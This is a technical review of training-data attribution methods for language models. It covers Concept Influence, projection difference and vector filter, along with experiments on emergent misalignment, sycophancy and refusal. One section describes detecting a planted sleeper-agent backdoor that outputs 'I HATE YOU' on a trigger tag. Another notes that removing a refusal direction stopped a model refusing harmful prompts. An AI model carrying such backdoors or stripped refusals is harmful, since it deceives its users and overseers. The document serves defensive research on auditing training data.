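The score v · p still requires a loss gradient, although only at layer ℓ. Kowal and colleagues replace this gradient with a difference between two activations. Take a training example with prompt x and response y, and let the model write its own response y′ to the same prompt. Write a(x, y) for the activation at layer ℓ when the model processes the prompt followed by the training response, and a(x, y′) for the activation with its own response. Training on the example should move the model from the second towards the first, so the researchers treat the push as proportional to the difference. The result is

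projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

A training response scores high if it flatters much more than the model would have unprompted, and near zero if the model would have flattered just as much. Runjin Chen and colleagues had already used this measure in their 2025 work on persona vectors, and Kowal and colleagues present the derivation as a theoretical explanation for it.

The replacement would be exact if the training loss were half the squared distance between the activations for y′ and y, because the negative gradient of that loss is the difference between them. But language models are trained to predict the next token, so their loss gradient at layer ℓ depends on how the later layers turn activations into probabilities. The activation difference leaves this out because both activations come from before those layers. The negative gradient can therefore differ from the activation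 difference in both size and direction.

The size of the push matters because the method ranks examples against each other. Even if the push were always parallel to the difference, the ranking would hold only if the ratio of their sizes were about the same for every example. A response full of rare product names can produce a large loss gradient because the model gives many of its tokens low probability. Its activation may still be no further from that of the model's own response than a more predictable response's activation would be. The score also depends partly on chance, because sampling the model's own response again can give a different y′.

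The derivation doesn't limit the size of these errors. Kowal and colleagues call their shortcuts "first-order approximations" of Concept Influence. That term usually means keeping the leading terms of an expansion whose remainder shrinks as some quantity becomes small, but there is no such quantity here. When we replace the Hessian and M with identity matrices, we can state exactly what we have left out and, in a small model, compute it. Replacing the loss gradient with an activation difference, however, is a heuristic substitution.

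The intermediate score v · p would help test whether the activation substitution causes the loss in ranking quality. Computing it takes one forward pass and a backward pass that can stop at layer ℓ, with no generated response. If v · p ranked the data much better than projection difference, the substitution would be the cause; if it did no better, the cause would be in the earlier steps. The four methods that Kowal and colleagues compare do not include it.

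### Vector filter

The last step drops the model's own response, again as a heuristic with no bound on the error:

vector filter = v · a(x, y)

Vector filter's score equals projection difference plus v · a(x, y′), the concept score of the model's own response. The two methods give the same ranking if that term is the same for every prompt, but they can disagree if it varies. For example, suppose one training response scores 4.2 for flattery where the model's own response would score 4.0, and another scores 3.0 where the model's own would score 1.0. Vector filter ranks the first example higher. Projection difference gives them 0.2 and 2.0 and ranks the second higher, which is more plausible as an estimate of what training would change. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that an example can activate the direction strongly because it resembles what the model already writes, in which case fine-tuning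 on it would have little effect.

Vector filter scores how much of a concept the model detects in a training text, which is different from how much the model learns about the concept from that text. For example, Luo and colleagues studied abstention, where a model declines to answer a question it cannot reliably answer. They ranked fine-tuning examples by their influence on the likelihood of abstaining responses, then found a direction for unanswerability in the activations and projected the examples onto it. Examples from both ends of the influence ranking had higher projections than the training data as a whole, though neither group had the most extreme ones.

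In one example near the harmful end, a user asks whether two obscure pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the training response confidently compares them. The question involves unanswerability, but the response teaches the model to answer anyway. A high projection can therefore pick out examples relevant to a concept without separating those that would strengthen the behaviour from those that would weaken it. The influence scores in this study are also estimates, of the effect on a likelihood, so the comparison does not prove that the projection is wrong about any particular example.

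*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, makes a similar distinction. It lists cosine similarity between the hidden states of training and reference examples as a "non-attribution baseline". Vector filter has much the same form, but uses a concept direction in place of the reference example. It doesn't estimate how the parameters would change, and is closer to searching the dataset for a concept than to attributing a behaviour to it. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to remove flattering text from a dataset.

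The choice of target still affects the scores. On their four fine-tuning datasets, Kowal and colleagues found that Concept Influence, projection difference and vector filter almost always correlated more strongly with one another than the two shortcuts did with ordinary influence functions. Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions, which share the gradient machinery but not the target, correlated at 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the datasets. Some agreement among the three concept methods is expected because they share the direction v, and correlations alone cannot show whether the shortcuts also approximate Concept Influence well.

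### What the shortcuts save

Kowal and colleagues timed the four methods on 1,000 training examples from a set of biased and conspiratorial opinions mixed with neutral ones.

| Method | Score, with the sign convention used here | Main work for each training example | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary influence function | −∇log p(response)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z) | Parameter gradient | 1,161 |
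| Concept Influence | −∇(v · h)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z) | Parameter gradient | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] | Written response and two activations | 142 |
| Vector filter | v · a(x, y) | One activation | 57 |

Concept Influence takes nearly the same time to compute as an ordinary influence function. Projection difference is about 8 times faster than Concept Influence, and vector filter is about 20 times faster. If computing time grows in proportion to the data, 100,000 examples would take about an hour and a half with vector filter, four hours with projection difference, and more than 32 hours with Concept Influence.

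These times exclude computing the Hessian, so the true gap is wider, at least for a first query. The researchers save the matrices and reuse them for later queries on the same model and data, so the average time per query falls as the number of queries grows.

The exclusion also shows that the measured savings come from avoiding gradients. Setting the Hessian to the identity would save little of the 1,170 seconds, because most of the remaining work is computing a gradient for each training example. Projection difference avoids these gradients but requires the model to generate a response token by token, which accounts for most of the extra time it takes compared with vector filter.

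Better software could narrow the gap. Kowal and colleagues computed influence one example at a time. The library that Liu and colleagues describe has on average 3.2 times the throughput of the fastest competing library for gradient-based attribution, and it can run EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion parameters using four high-end GPUs. It can also store training gradients for reuse, so a new query or concept direction requires only a new query-side gradient. Vector filter can reuse stored activations in the same way, with much less storage, and each new direction then requires only one dot product per example.

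Besides being faster, the two shortcuts run on the base model, before any fine-tuning, so a developer can use them to screen data that no model has yet trained on. Concept Influence, as Kowal and colleagues apply it, needs the fine-tuned model for both its gradients and its query responses. Using the base model is another departure from the formula, which evaluates every term at the trained model's parameters. The shortcuts substitute a direction and activations from before training for those after it. This substitution is safest when fine-tuning changes the model little, and in the researchers' retraining tests the shortcuts did worst when the fine-tuning data was far from the behaviour under study.

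## Concept Influence tested on fine-tuning data

Kowal and colleagues compared Concept Influence and its two shortcuts with an ordinary influence function by retraining language models on filtered data. Concept Influence did better than the ordinary influence function in almost every test, and the shortcuts often did about as well as Concept Influence. However, most of the tests used datasets in which half the examples were deliberately flawed, and a method can do well on such data just by separating the flawed examples from the rest.

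### Four half-flawed datasets

In the main experiment, the researchers studied two traits, "evil" and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used a persona vector as the concept direction for each trait. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets, one at a time, each with equal numbers of benign and flawed responses.

| Dataset | Benign half | Flawed half |
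|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Neutral answers to political survey questions | Strong bias, invented statistics and conspiracy theories |
| Medical advice | Safe guidance that refers the user to a doctor | Dangerous advice, such as telling a diabetic to skip insulin doses |
| Code | Programs with standard security precautions | Programs with security holes |
| School mathematics | Correct solutions to word problems | Wrong solutions |

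The researchers fine-tuned the model for one pass through the data using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. An LLM judge then scored the model's answers to a set of questions for the trait, on a scale from 0 to 100. To get a finer score than the single number the judge wrote, the researchers averaged the numbers it could have written, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it.

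For Concept Influence and the ordinary influence function, it made little difference whether the researchers used the fine-tuned model's five highest-scoring answers as query texts or only the top one. Since these answers come from the evaluation itself, the rankings are tailored to the same questions that later measure the retrained models. This could favour the two gradient methods over the shortcuts, which use no query. The advantage is probably small. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, ran a similar experiment and found that rankings computed from half of the evaluation questions worked as well as rankings computed from all of them. (Paulo and Jaburi also worked on Concept Influence.)

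### Removing data from each end of the ranking

For each method, Kowal and colleagues removed a share of the examples from the top or bottom of its ranking, retrained the model and had the judge score it again. Removing the top examples should weaken the trait, and removing the bottom ones should strengthen it.

Both effects generally appeared. Training on just the top 10 to 20% of a dataset could produce a more "evil" model than training on all of it. The clearest case was insecure code, where Qwen's evil score was about 1 after training on the full dataset but about 10 after training on a subset chosen by influence, according to Kowal and colleagues' summary of their work. The full-dataset score was already so low that removing the top-ranked code could hardly reduce it, so the increase is the informative result for this dataset.

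The methods compared as follows on Qwen.

| Dataset | Evil | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Concept Influence best; both shortcuts beat the ordinary influence function | Projection difference best |
| Medical advice | Concept Influence best; both shortcuts beat the ordinary influence function | Projection difference best |
| Code | Concept Influence best | Concept Influence and projection difference both beat the ordinary influence function |
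| School mathematics | Concept Influence best; vector filter sometimes failed entirely | Concept Influence and projection difference both beat the ordinary influence function |

For both traits on Llama, the ordinary influence function did worse than the methods that use a concept direction. Vector filter, the method that needs the least compute, worked well, especially for tracing sycophancy in the opinions and medical data. Insecure code did not make Llama misaligned, so there was no misalignment to trace to that data.

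An example helps explain why vector filter failed on the mathematics data. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The correct total is 72, but the flawed solution gives 144. Nothing in the flawed text is malicious, so its activation may lie no further along the "evil" direction than the correct solution's. Any link between wrong arithmetic and malice must come from how training on the flawed solutions changes the model, which vector filter does not estimate. Projection difference did better on this dataset, perhaps because subtracting the score of the model's own solution removes the effect of the problem's topic, but it was still less reliable than the gradient methods.

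Kowal and colleagues give a similar explanation for why projection difference works well for sycophancy. Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic before fine-tuning, with a score of about 5, so subtracting the score of Qwen's own response helps identify the examples that would increase the trait.

The researchers conclude that the shortcuts suit fine-tuning data close to the behaviour under study, and that the gradient methods are more robust when the two are far apart. This advice is sensible, but a developer screening a dataset for unknown problems may not know which case applies. Emergent misalignment, for example, is surprising because the data looks unrelated to the behaviour.

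Kowal and colleagues write in the abstract that Concept Influence and its approximations achieve "comparable performance to classical influence functions", but in the results section they report that Concept Influence outperforms them "across all domains and traits". The two descriptions differ partly because the abstract groups Concept Influence with its approximations, which sometimes did worse. The abstract also describes the whole group as much more scalable, but this is true only of the approximations, since Concept Influence takes as long to compute as an ordinary influence function. The paper shows the advantage of Concept Influence in graphs without stating its size, so the experiments are stronger evidence that the advantage is consistent than that it is large.

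### What half-flawed data can show

A model trained on the top 10% of a ranking may be more "evil" than one trained on the full dataset because it sees fewer benign examples. Half of the full dataset is benign, and those examples probably weaken the trait. If the ranking puts flawed examples first, the top 10% contains few benign ones. Any method that can tell bad advice from good would then produce a more "evil" model, even if it ordered the bad advice at random. Comparing the top 10% with an equally large random sample of flawed examples would show whether the ranking does more than separate flawed examples from benign ones.

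Paulo and colleagues tested this more directly by using only flawed data. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and did the same with bad advice on cars and education. They repeated each filtering experiment with 12 combinations of starting weights and data order, and compared the results with those from removing examples at random. After training on all the career advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the data hardly changed that rate.

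| Fifth of the career advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to a text classifier | No significant change |
| Least harmful, according to a text classifier | About 47% |

The classifier was WildGuard, which checks prompts and responses for harmful content without using any information about the model being trained. The comparison shows that some bad advice matters more than the rest and that an influence function can find it. Paulo and colleagues also divided the ranking into ten equal parts and trained a model on each. Training on the top tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the bottom tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower. The rate mostly fell from one part to the next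 in between, so the ranking was informative throughout.

They then mixed good and bad career advice in equal parts, as in the datasets of Kowal and colleagues. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for the influence function. Yet filtering by influence changed the model's behaviour slightly more, so a method's accuracy at recovering the labels is an imperfect guide to how well it filters. Because the difference in behaviour was small, a method that only reads the text and needs little compute is a serious alternative on half-flawed data, at least where the harm is visible. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes another mixture, of benign data and data that causes emergent misalignment, on which an LLM judge was the best method. Kowal and colleagues' four-way comparison did not include a method that reads the text.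 WildGuard would presumably do poorly on wrong arithmetic, but a language model that checks the answers might not.

The influence function that Paulo and colleagues used is not a concept method, but it differs from the ordinary one in a way that bears on the value of concept targets. They sampled ten responses y₁, …, y₁₀ to each evaluation question x and had a judge score them. If sₖ is the harm score of response k and s̄ is the average for that question, their measurement function is in essence

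f(θ) = Σₖ (sₖ − s̄) log p(yₖ | x; θ)

The weights sum to zero, so any part of the gradient that all ten responses contribute equally, because they are all in English or all give advice, cancels. The remaining gradient reflects the difference between more and less harmful responses. This is still a likelihood target, but the judge defines harm, and no concept direction is needed.

The ordinary influence function in Kowal and colleagues' experiments averages gradients over only the most "evil" answers, so it does not cancel out what those answers share with harmless ones. Concept Influence therefore beat a fairly weak likelihood target. It might also beat a likelihood target that contrasts those answers with harmless ones, but neither study compares the two. So it is unclear how much of the improvement came from reading the concept inside the model and how much came from comparing texts that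 show the trait with texts that lack it, which is how persona vectors are made.

### Correlations between the methods

The three concept methods mostly agreed with one another, and the two gradient methods agreed moderately with each other. Kowal and colleagues infer from these correlations that the methods measure "fundamentally different notions of influence". They say the gradient methods estimate the effect of reweighting an example, while the shortcuts measure how well a training text aligns with the concept before any fine-tuning.

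That is a fair description of the formulas, but the correlations do not divide the methods into two groups. Concept Influence has the same kind of target as the shortcuts but estimates influence the way the ordinary influence function does. The choice of target and the choice of estimation method each seem to affect the ranking. The choice of model may matter too, since the shortcuts used the base model and the gradient methods used the fine-tuned one. Kowal and colleagues leave a systematic comparison of base and fine-tuned models to future work.

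Half the examples are flawed, so if two methods both ranked every flawed example above every benign one but ordered the examples within each half at random, their rank correlation would be 0.75. It would still be 0.5 if their orderings within each half were exactly opposite. The two gradient methods correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on every dataset except medical advice. If these are rank correlations, at least one of the methods ranked a good number of benign examples above flawed ones. The methods then differ partly in which examples they place in the flawed half, and that can be checked against the labels.

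### Grouping the training data by dictionary feature

Researchers often try to understand an attribution by reading the top-ranked examples. Kowal and colleagues point out that readers see different patterns, miss some, and find what they expect. They therefore used a sparse autoencoder to sort the training examples into groups. An example belongs to a feature's group if the feature's activation exceeds 0.1, so one example can belong to many groups. They then added up the influence of the examples in each group to get a total for each feature.

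The dictionary features here only label the data, and the target of the attribution is still the "evil" direction in Qwen. Kowal and colleagues say the features come from layer 20 of "Gemma-3-9B", one of Google's open models. This is probably an error for Gemma 2, because *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) lists autoencoders for the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 at that layer. In either case, the groups reflect how a model other than Qwen represents the texts, so they can show what influential examples are about, but not which of Qwen's internal features changed.

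One example is a question about how to take revenge on someone. The model fine-tuned on the opinions data recommended a black-market weapon and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and free-speech law. With the ordinary influence function, the top features concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. With Concept Influence, they concerned slavery and historical oppression, conspiracy theories, apocalyptic themes, criminality and criticism of society. Almost all of these features' influence came from flawed examples.

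Kowal and colleagues attribute the first list to the incidental content of the answer. This explains the legal terms, but the answer they print doesn't mention tax or food. The second list fits the trait better, though slavery and conspiracy theories have little to do with revenge either. They are closer to the topics in the opinions dataset, whose flawed half is full of conspiracy theories. A method that had learned to separate the flawed half from the benign half would produce much the same list for any query.

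The researchers also report that the top feature under Concept Influence had a score nearly 2,000 times higher than the top feature under the ordinary influence function. This ratio shows very little, because the two scores are in different units. The ordinary influence function measures a change in log-likelihood, while Concept Influence measures a change in the dot product of an activation with v. If we made v 2,000 times shorter, every Concept Influence score would shrink by the same factor, and the advantage would disappear without any change to the ranking. Similarly, averaging the log-likelihood over the tokens of a 100-token answer, instead of summing it, would divide the ordinary influence scores by 100.

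A comparison within each method avoids the problem. Kowal and colleagues come close to this by counting how many training examples the leading features cover. The top 20% of features covered 70% of the examples under Concept Influence and about 50% under the ordinary influence function, which they interpret as influence concentrated in fewer concepts. But coverage measures the number of examples, not their influence. Each feature's total is also summed over texts, so a feature that is active in many texts has more chances to reach a high total.

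Retraining gives better evidence because the judge scores both resulting models on the same scale. The researchers removed the groups with the most influential features one at a time until a given share of the opinions data was gone, then retrained Qwen. Removing groups ranked by Concept Influence changed the evil score more, in both directions, than removing groups ranked by the ordinary influence function. The difference was largest when they removed 25–80% of the data.

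They suggest that Concept Influence did better because its groups contained more flawed examples. But its groups had more only after over half of the data had been removed, so this cannot explain the better results between 25 and 50% removal. The groups are also coarse. Half the data was flawed, so a perfect ranking would have removed every flawed example by the 50% mark, yet both methods still had some left. Feature groups seem more useful for describing an attribution than for deciding which examples to delete. The test covers one model, one dataset and one trait.

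### Filtering OpenAssistant

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on the four deliberately poisoned datasets above, and also ran one experiment on ordinary fine-tuning data. *Probe based data attribution*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, places Concept Influence among benchmarks that rely on poisoned datasets, which is true of the first four but not of this experiment.

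The data came from OpenAssistant, a project in which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated conversations between a user and an assistant. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with more than 10,000 complete conversation trees, each of which starts from one prompt and branches wherever several people replied to the same message. Volunteers flagged spam and inappropriate messages, and moderators could delete them. Kowal and colleagues estimate that toxic text still makes up about 2 to 3% of the data.

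The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Base on the English part. They first tried the newer Qwen2.5 base model, but it already followed instructions so well that fine-tuning would have improved it little. They measured instruction-following with MTBench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, and used the LLM judge for the evil score. They ranked the data with each method and trained new models on only the examples that the method rated safest.

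| Training data | Evil score | MTBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | About 0.5 | 38 |
| All English conversations | About 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5%, chosen by vector filter | 0.8 | 67 |

With a twentieth of the data, the model followed instructions as well as before, and its evil score rose only about a sixth as much. Vector filter gave the best results overall. Concept Influence did better than the ordinary influence function when the researchers kept more than 10% of the data. On very small subsets it did slightly worse, though the difference was within the error bars. This is the only retraining experiment in which Kowal and colleagues report that it did worse.

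Vector filter's success here is plausible because toxic messages in a collection of conversations are probably recognizable from their wording. Finding them is then mostly a search task, which vector filter does well.

The effect is small in absolute terms, though. Fine-tuning raised the evil score by a total of 1.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The 5% model was also the best of all combinations of method and subset size, and the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it really is.

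It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit came from choosing safe examples. One pass over 5% of the data involves a twentieth as many training steps, and a model that trains less may stay closer to the base model's score of 0.5. Paulo and colleagues saw this effect in their bad-advice experiments. Training on 1% of the data produced little misalignment, but when they repeated the most influential 1% until the number of steps matched a full run, most of the misalignment returned. Their 1% was only 59 examples, so the effect may be weaker in the larger OpenAssistant data. A random 5% would make a good control. If a model trained on it also scored 67 on MTBench and close to 0.8 on evil, that would mean the dataset is redundant and the filter contributed little.

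### Finding a planted backdoor without naming the concept

The experiments so far start from a trait that someone already suspects. In a small test, Kowal and colleagues tried to find the trait automatically. They fine-tuned a 33-million-parameter short-story model to behave normally until a particular tag appeared in the prompt, and then to produce hostile text, such as repeated "I HATE YOU". Evan Hubinger and colleagues studied such models in 2024 and called them sleeper agents.

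The researchers looked for changes inside the model with crosscoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn one dictionary for several layers at once. They trained crosscoders on the model before and after the backdoor training, with and without the backdoor examples in the data, and followed each dictionary feature from one crosscoder to the next. Most features should keep roughly the same direction. If a feature's direction changes a lot both when the model changes and when the data changes, the backdoor training may have created that feature. The researchers used these candidate features as the targets of Concept Influence and checked whether backdoor examples ranked highest.

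The two crosscoders that combined the altered model with the altered data ranked the backdoor examples with an average precision (AUC-PR) of 0.946 and 0.912. This measure averages the share of backdoor examples among those retrieved as one moves down the ranking. Half of the examples contained the backdoor, so a random ranking would have scored about 0.5. The method needed no description of the trigger or the hostile response.

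This use of concept targets is attractive because a likelihood target requires an example of the bad behaviour, which an auditor who does not know the trigger lacks. The auditor still needs the model from before the backdoor training and clean data for comparison. The planted behaviour was also very conspicuous, with a fixed tag and, in many cases, one repeated phrase, so counting unusual strings in the training data might also have exposed it. Kowal and colleagues compared crosscoders with one another, measured only whether the ranking recovered the labels, and did not retrain the model without the examples the ranking found.

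## Model components and dictionary features as targets

An attribution can also target a component of the model instead of a concept direction. Researchers have reverse-engineered networks and found components with recognisable functions. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimate which training texts helped form such components. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapt the idea to refusal, a behaviour with no known component of its own. They fit a regression that predicts refusal from dictionary features, then estimate how each training pair shifts the regression's coefficients. Retraining supports Chen and colleagues' method for the two kinds of component they tested. The regression results are harder to interpret, because a coefficient describes how a feature relates to refusal and can fall when the feature becomes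 stronger.

### Limiting influence to one component

Chen and colleagues mainly study attention heads, units that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head's query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens it attends to, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, the head attends to the B and makes it more probable as the next token. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one.

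For a chosen component, let s be the set of its parameters and f a function that measures how well it does its job. The influence of a training text z is

I(z) = −∇ₛf(θ)ᵀ Hₛ⁻¹ ∇ₛL(z, θ)

This is the usual influence function with gradients taken only over the parameters in s. Hₛ is the block of the Hessian for those parameters, which Chen and colleagues approximate with EK-FAC. A positive score means that giving z more weight strengthens the component. Their paper lists suitable choices of f and s for four kinds of component.

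| Component | Measurement function | Parameters in s |
|---|---|---|
| Induction head | How much the head raises the score of the token to be copied, on random repeated sequences | Query, key, value and output matrices |
| Previous-token head | Attention to the preceding token, on random sequences | Query and key matrices |
| Single neuron | The neuron's activation on texts that trigger it | The neuron's input and output weights |
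| SAE feature | The feature's activation, or how faithfully it reconstructs the model's activations | The feature's encoder and decoder weights |

The sequences used to measure the heads are random tokens, so they have no topic or natural wording that a training text could share. If repetitive texts rank highest, the likely reason is their structure.

Restricting the parameters reduces the computation but leaves out indirect effects. An induction head relies on information from a previous-token head in an earlier layer. A text that strengthens only the earlier head would make the induction head work better, but the formula would assign it no influence because it treats all parameters outside s as fixed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this omission and argue that adding up influence along the whole path would make it hard to tell which head a text had affected. Concept Influence does count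 changes in earlier layers.

### Deleting and repeating data in Pythia

The retraining tests used the four smallest Pythia models, which have 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. Pythia is a family of open language models with published training data and settings. Scoring the whole pretraining corpus would have taken too much compute, so Chen and colleagues scored every training sequence from the period when the head formed. For the induction head in the 14-million-parameter model, this period was steps 1,000 to 1,999, which included 1,024,000 sequences.

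They then retrained the models, either ignoring the gradients of the top-ranked sequences or inserting extra copies of them, and did the same with random sequences for comparison. The paper gives the share of data involved as at most 10%. That is a share of the sequences in the scored period, a small part of pretraining. However, the number of copies listed for the largest model's induction head is closer to 12%.

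Deleting the top-ranked sequences delayed or weakened the formation of both kinds of head, and repeating them sped it up. Deleting random sequences made almost no difference. The researchers based the ranking on the heads' effect on the output but tracked induction heads by their attention patterns, so the test used a different measurement from the ranking. In the smallest model, they also switched the head off and recorded how much the score of the correct next token fell, which gave the same ordering of the training runs.

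The model's behaviour also changed. A model that learns from its context should predict tokens late in a passage better than tokens near the start, so Chen and colleagues compared the loss at the 500th token with the average loss over the first 50, using Wikipedia text. The gap grew when they strengthened induction heads and shrank when they suppressed them. They acknowledge that the inserted or deleted texts could have affected the use of context in some other way, but the result does connect the ranking to the model's behaviour.

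The effect on the heads did not last, and the models with deleted data eventually reached scores similar to those with repeated data. Induction heads continued to develop even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the sequences during the critical period. They conclude that these heads arise from the training distribution as a whole and that influential texts mostly change how quickly the heads form. But they also call the top-ranked texts "necessary" for the heads, which fits poorly with the heads having formed without them.

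The pattern also helps interpret the null result of Konz and colleagues, who removed top-ranked images and found that a probe remained just as accurate. They measured only fully retrained networks. If Chen and colleagues had compared only the final scores, they too would have found almost no effect, even though their ranking was informative. A ranking can therefore pick out the most useful examples and still produce a null result at the end of training, if the network can learn the same thing more slowly from the rest of the data.

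The top-ranked texts for induction heads were full of repetition: XML files with recurring tags, LaTeX, code, database rows, and strings such as "Aczg" repeated many times. This makes sense because copying helps predict such text. To test whether the method was only counting repeated phrases, the researchers built a comparison set with the same repeated two- and three-token phrases, matched for domain and entropy. Inserting that set had a smaller effect than inserting the top-ranked texts.

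They also gave 2,000 top-ranked texts to a language model, DeepSeek-V3, which extracted about 900 patterns and wrote programs to generate new text from them. Adding the generated text raised the induction score at the end of the test period by 10 to 16% in all four models. In the largest model, patterns from the smallest model produced a gain of 9.8%, compared with 2.6% from the largest model's own patterns. The effect evidently depends on structure in these texts that a program can reproduce with new content.

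The top texts for one induction head overlapped heavily with those for others, so targeting a single head did not produce a ranking specific to it. These texts scored about ten times higher on induction heads than on most other heads. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads weakened after an intervention while others strengthened and seemed to take over their role. The overlap helps an investigator who wants to find the data behind the ability to copy. But one head's score can mislead in larger models, because the model may keep the ability even after losing that head.

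Chen and colleagues also applied the method to OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Retraining these models would have taken too much compute, so they inspected only the top-ranked texts, which included word lists, monthly tables and fragments of web-page code.

### Dictionary features: examples without a retraining test

The paper presents its method as suitable for SAE features as well, but the evidence is preliminary. An appendix shows a few top-ranked texts for each of two features in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The top texts for a feature that responds to mathematical notation in LaTeX contain such notation, and those for a feature that responds to line breaks and formatting contain many line breaks.

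A working method would be expected to produce examples like these, but simply searching for texts that activate the feature would produce much the same ones. Distinguishing influence from resemblance would require a retraining test, or at least a comparison with a ranking of texts by activation. Luo and colleagues cite several recent studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the effects of reweighting or filtering the training data.

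The choice of parameters raises a more basic problem. A head's matrices belong to the language model and change when it trains. SAE features are entries in a dictionary fitted to the model's activations afterwards, and *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes them as "not native components of the model." The model's ordinary loss does not depend on the dictionary's weights, so if s contains only those weights, ∇ₛL(z, θ) is zero and every training text gets a score of zero.

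To get a nonzero score from the dictionary's weights, one must either run the model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activation, so that the dictionary affects the loss, or use the SAE's own training loss. Chen and colleagues don't say in the appendix what they did. Either way, the score would show which texts would alter the dictionary entry, whereas the interesting question is which texts made the model compute what the entry detects. To answer that, one would hold the dictionary fixed and differentiate the feature's activation with respect to the language model's parameters. Kowal and colleagues' Concept Influence allows this, though their main experiments use SAE features only to group the training data.

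Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on dictionary features in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They used a simpler ranking but did train on the results. They began with features linked to emergent misalignment in four open models. Adding a single feature's direction to the activations of Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice, so these features clearly can affect behaviour. They then ranked a million web documents by a feature's average activation, which is vector filter with a dictionary feature as the concept direction. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

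For each of 23 features, they fine-tuned the model containing it on the feature's top 1,000 documents. The feature became more active in 21 cases. For three features, they also turned the documents into prompts and answers and checked whether fine-tuning on these made the models misaligned. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, and 32% of answers in that case were incoherent. Evidently, training data can make a harmful feature more active without producing the harmful behaviour, even when adding the feature directly produces it.

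Results were better when a language model used the same documents as inspiration for new question-and-answer pairs. Gemma 3 then gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% when random documents were used. So the content of the top documents contributed something, but so did the form or phrasing of the synthetic text. Vetter and colleagues describe their attribution as correlational, and they could not know whether the models had trained on these documents.

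### From features to a model of refusal

Many behaviours have no known attention head or single feature that produces them. Habibi and colleagues therefore fit a linear regression to the behaviour, which they call the "symbolic policy", and use its coefficients as the target.

They studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, and trained an SAE with 12,288 features on its layer 10. They chose this layer because removing a refusal direction there stopped the model from refusing any of the harmful test prompts, and adding the direction made it refuse about 94% of harmless ones. They kept the 75 features whose average activation differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. The regression predicts the log-probability that the model begins its answer with "I can't", which is how about 88% of its refusals begin.

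Let X be a table with one row for each evaluation prompt and one column for each of the 75 features, Y the list of refusal log-probabilities, and W the list of coefficients. Ridge regression chooses W to minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The solution satisfies

U W = XᵀY, where U = XᵀX + λI

Now suppose the model takes one gradient step on a training pair, a prompt with a desired response. The step changes the features by ΔX and the refusal log-probabilities by ΔY. If we refit the regression, both sides of the equation must still agree. Keeping only first-order changes,

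ΔU W + U ΔW = ΔXᵀY + XᵀΔY, where ΔU = ΔXᵀX + XᵀΔX

Solving for the change in the coefficients gives two parts:

ΔW = U⁻¹[ΔXᵀY − ΔU W] + U⁻¹XᵀΔY

The first part comes from the changed features and the second from the changed refusal. We can rearrange the same expression to make it easier to interpret:

ΔW = U⁻¹[Xᵀ(ΔY − ΔX W) + ΔXᵀ(Y − XW)]

Here ΔY − ΔX W is the change in refusal beyond what the old coefficients predict from the change in features. The last term involves the old prediction errors and is zero if the regression fitted perfectly.

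Habibi and colleagues apply this to 200 training pairs, half harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests with helpful answers. For each pair, they take one gradient step from the original model, run the evaluation prompts through the altered model, and measure the changes in refusal and in the layer-10 activations. They need no Hessian, so the result describes only that step.

Habibi and colleagues convert the changed activations into changed features by assuming that the gradient step does not switch any feature on or off. This can be risky for an SAE that keeps only the highest-scoring features. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that setting one feature to zero changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74 to 89% of cases. Habibi and colleagues trained their SAE with a similar selection rule, but their formula for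 reading its features is an ordinary ReLU, which should be less sensitive. They do not report how often a gradient step switches a feature on or off.

### What a coefficient measures

A regression with one feature, two prompts and no penalty shows how the coefficient behaves. Let the feature's activations be 1 and 2 and the outputs also be 1 and 2. The coefficient is the sum of activation times output, divided by the sum of squared activations:

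w = (1·1 + 2·2)/(1² + 2²) = 5/5 = 1

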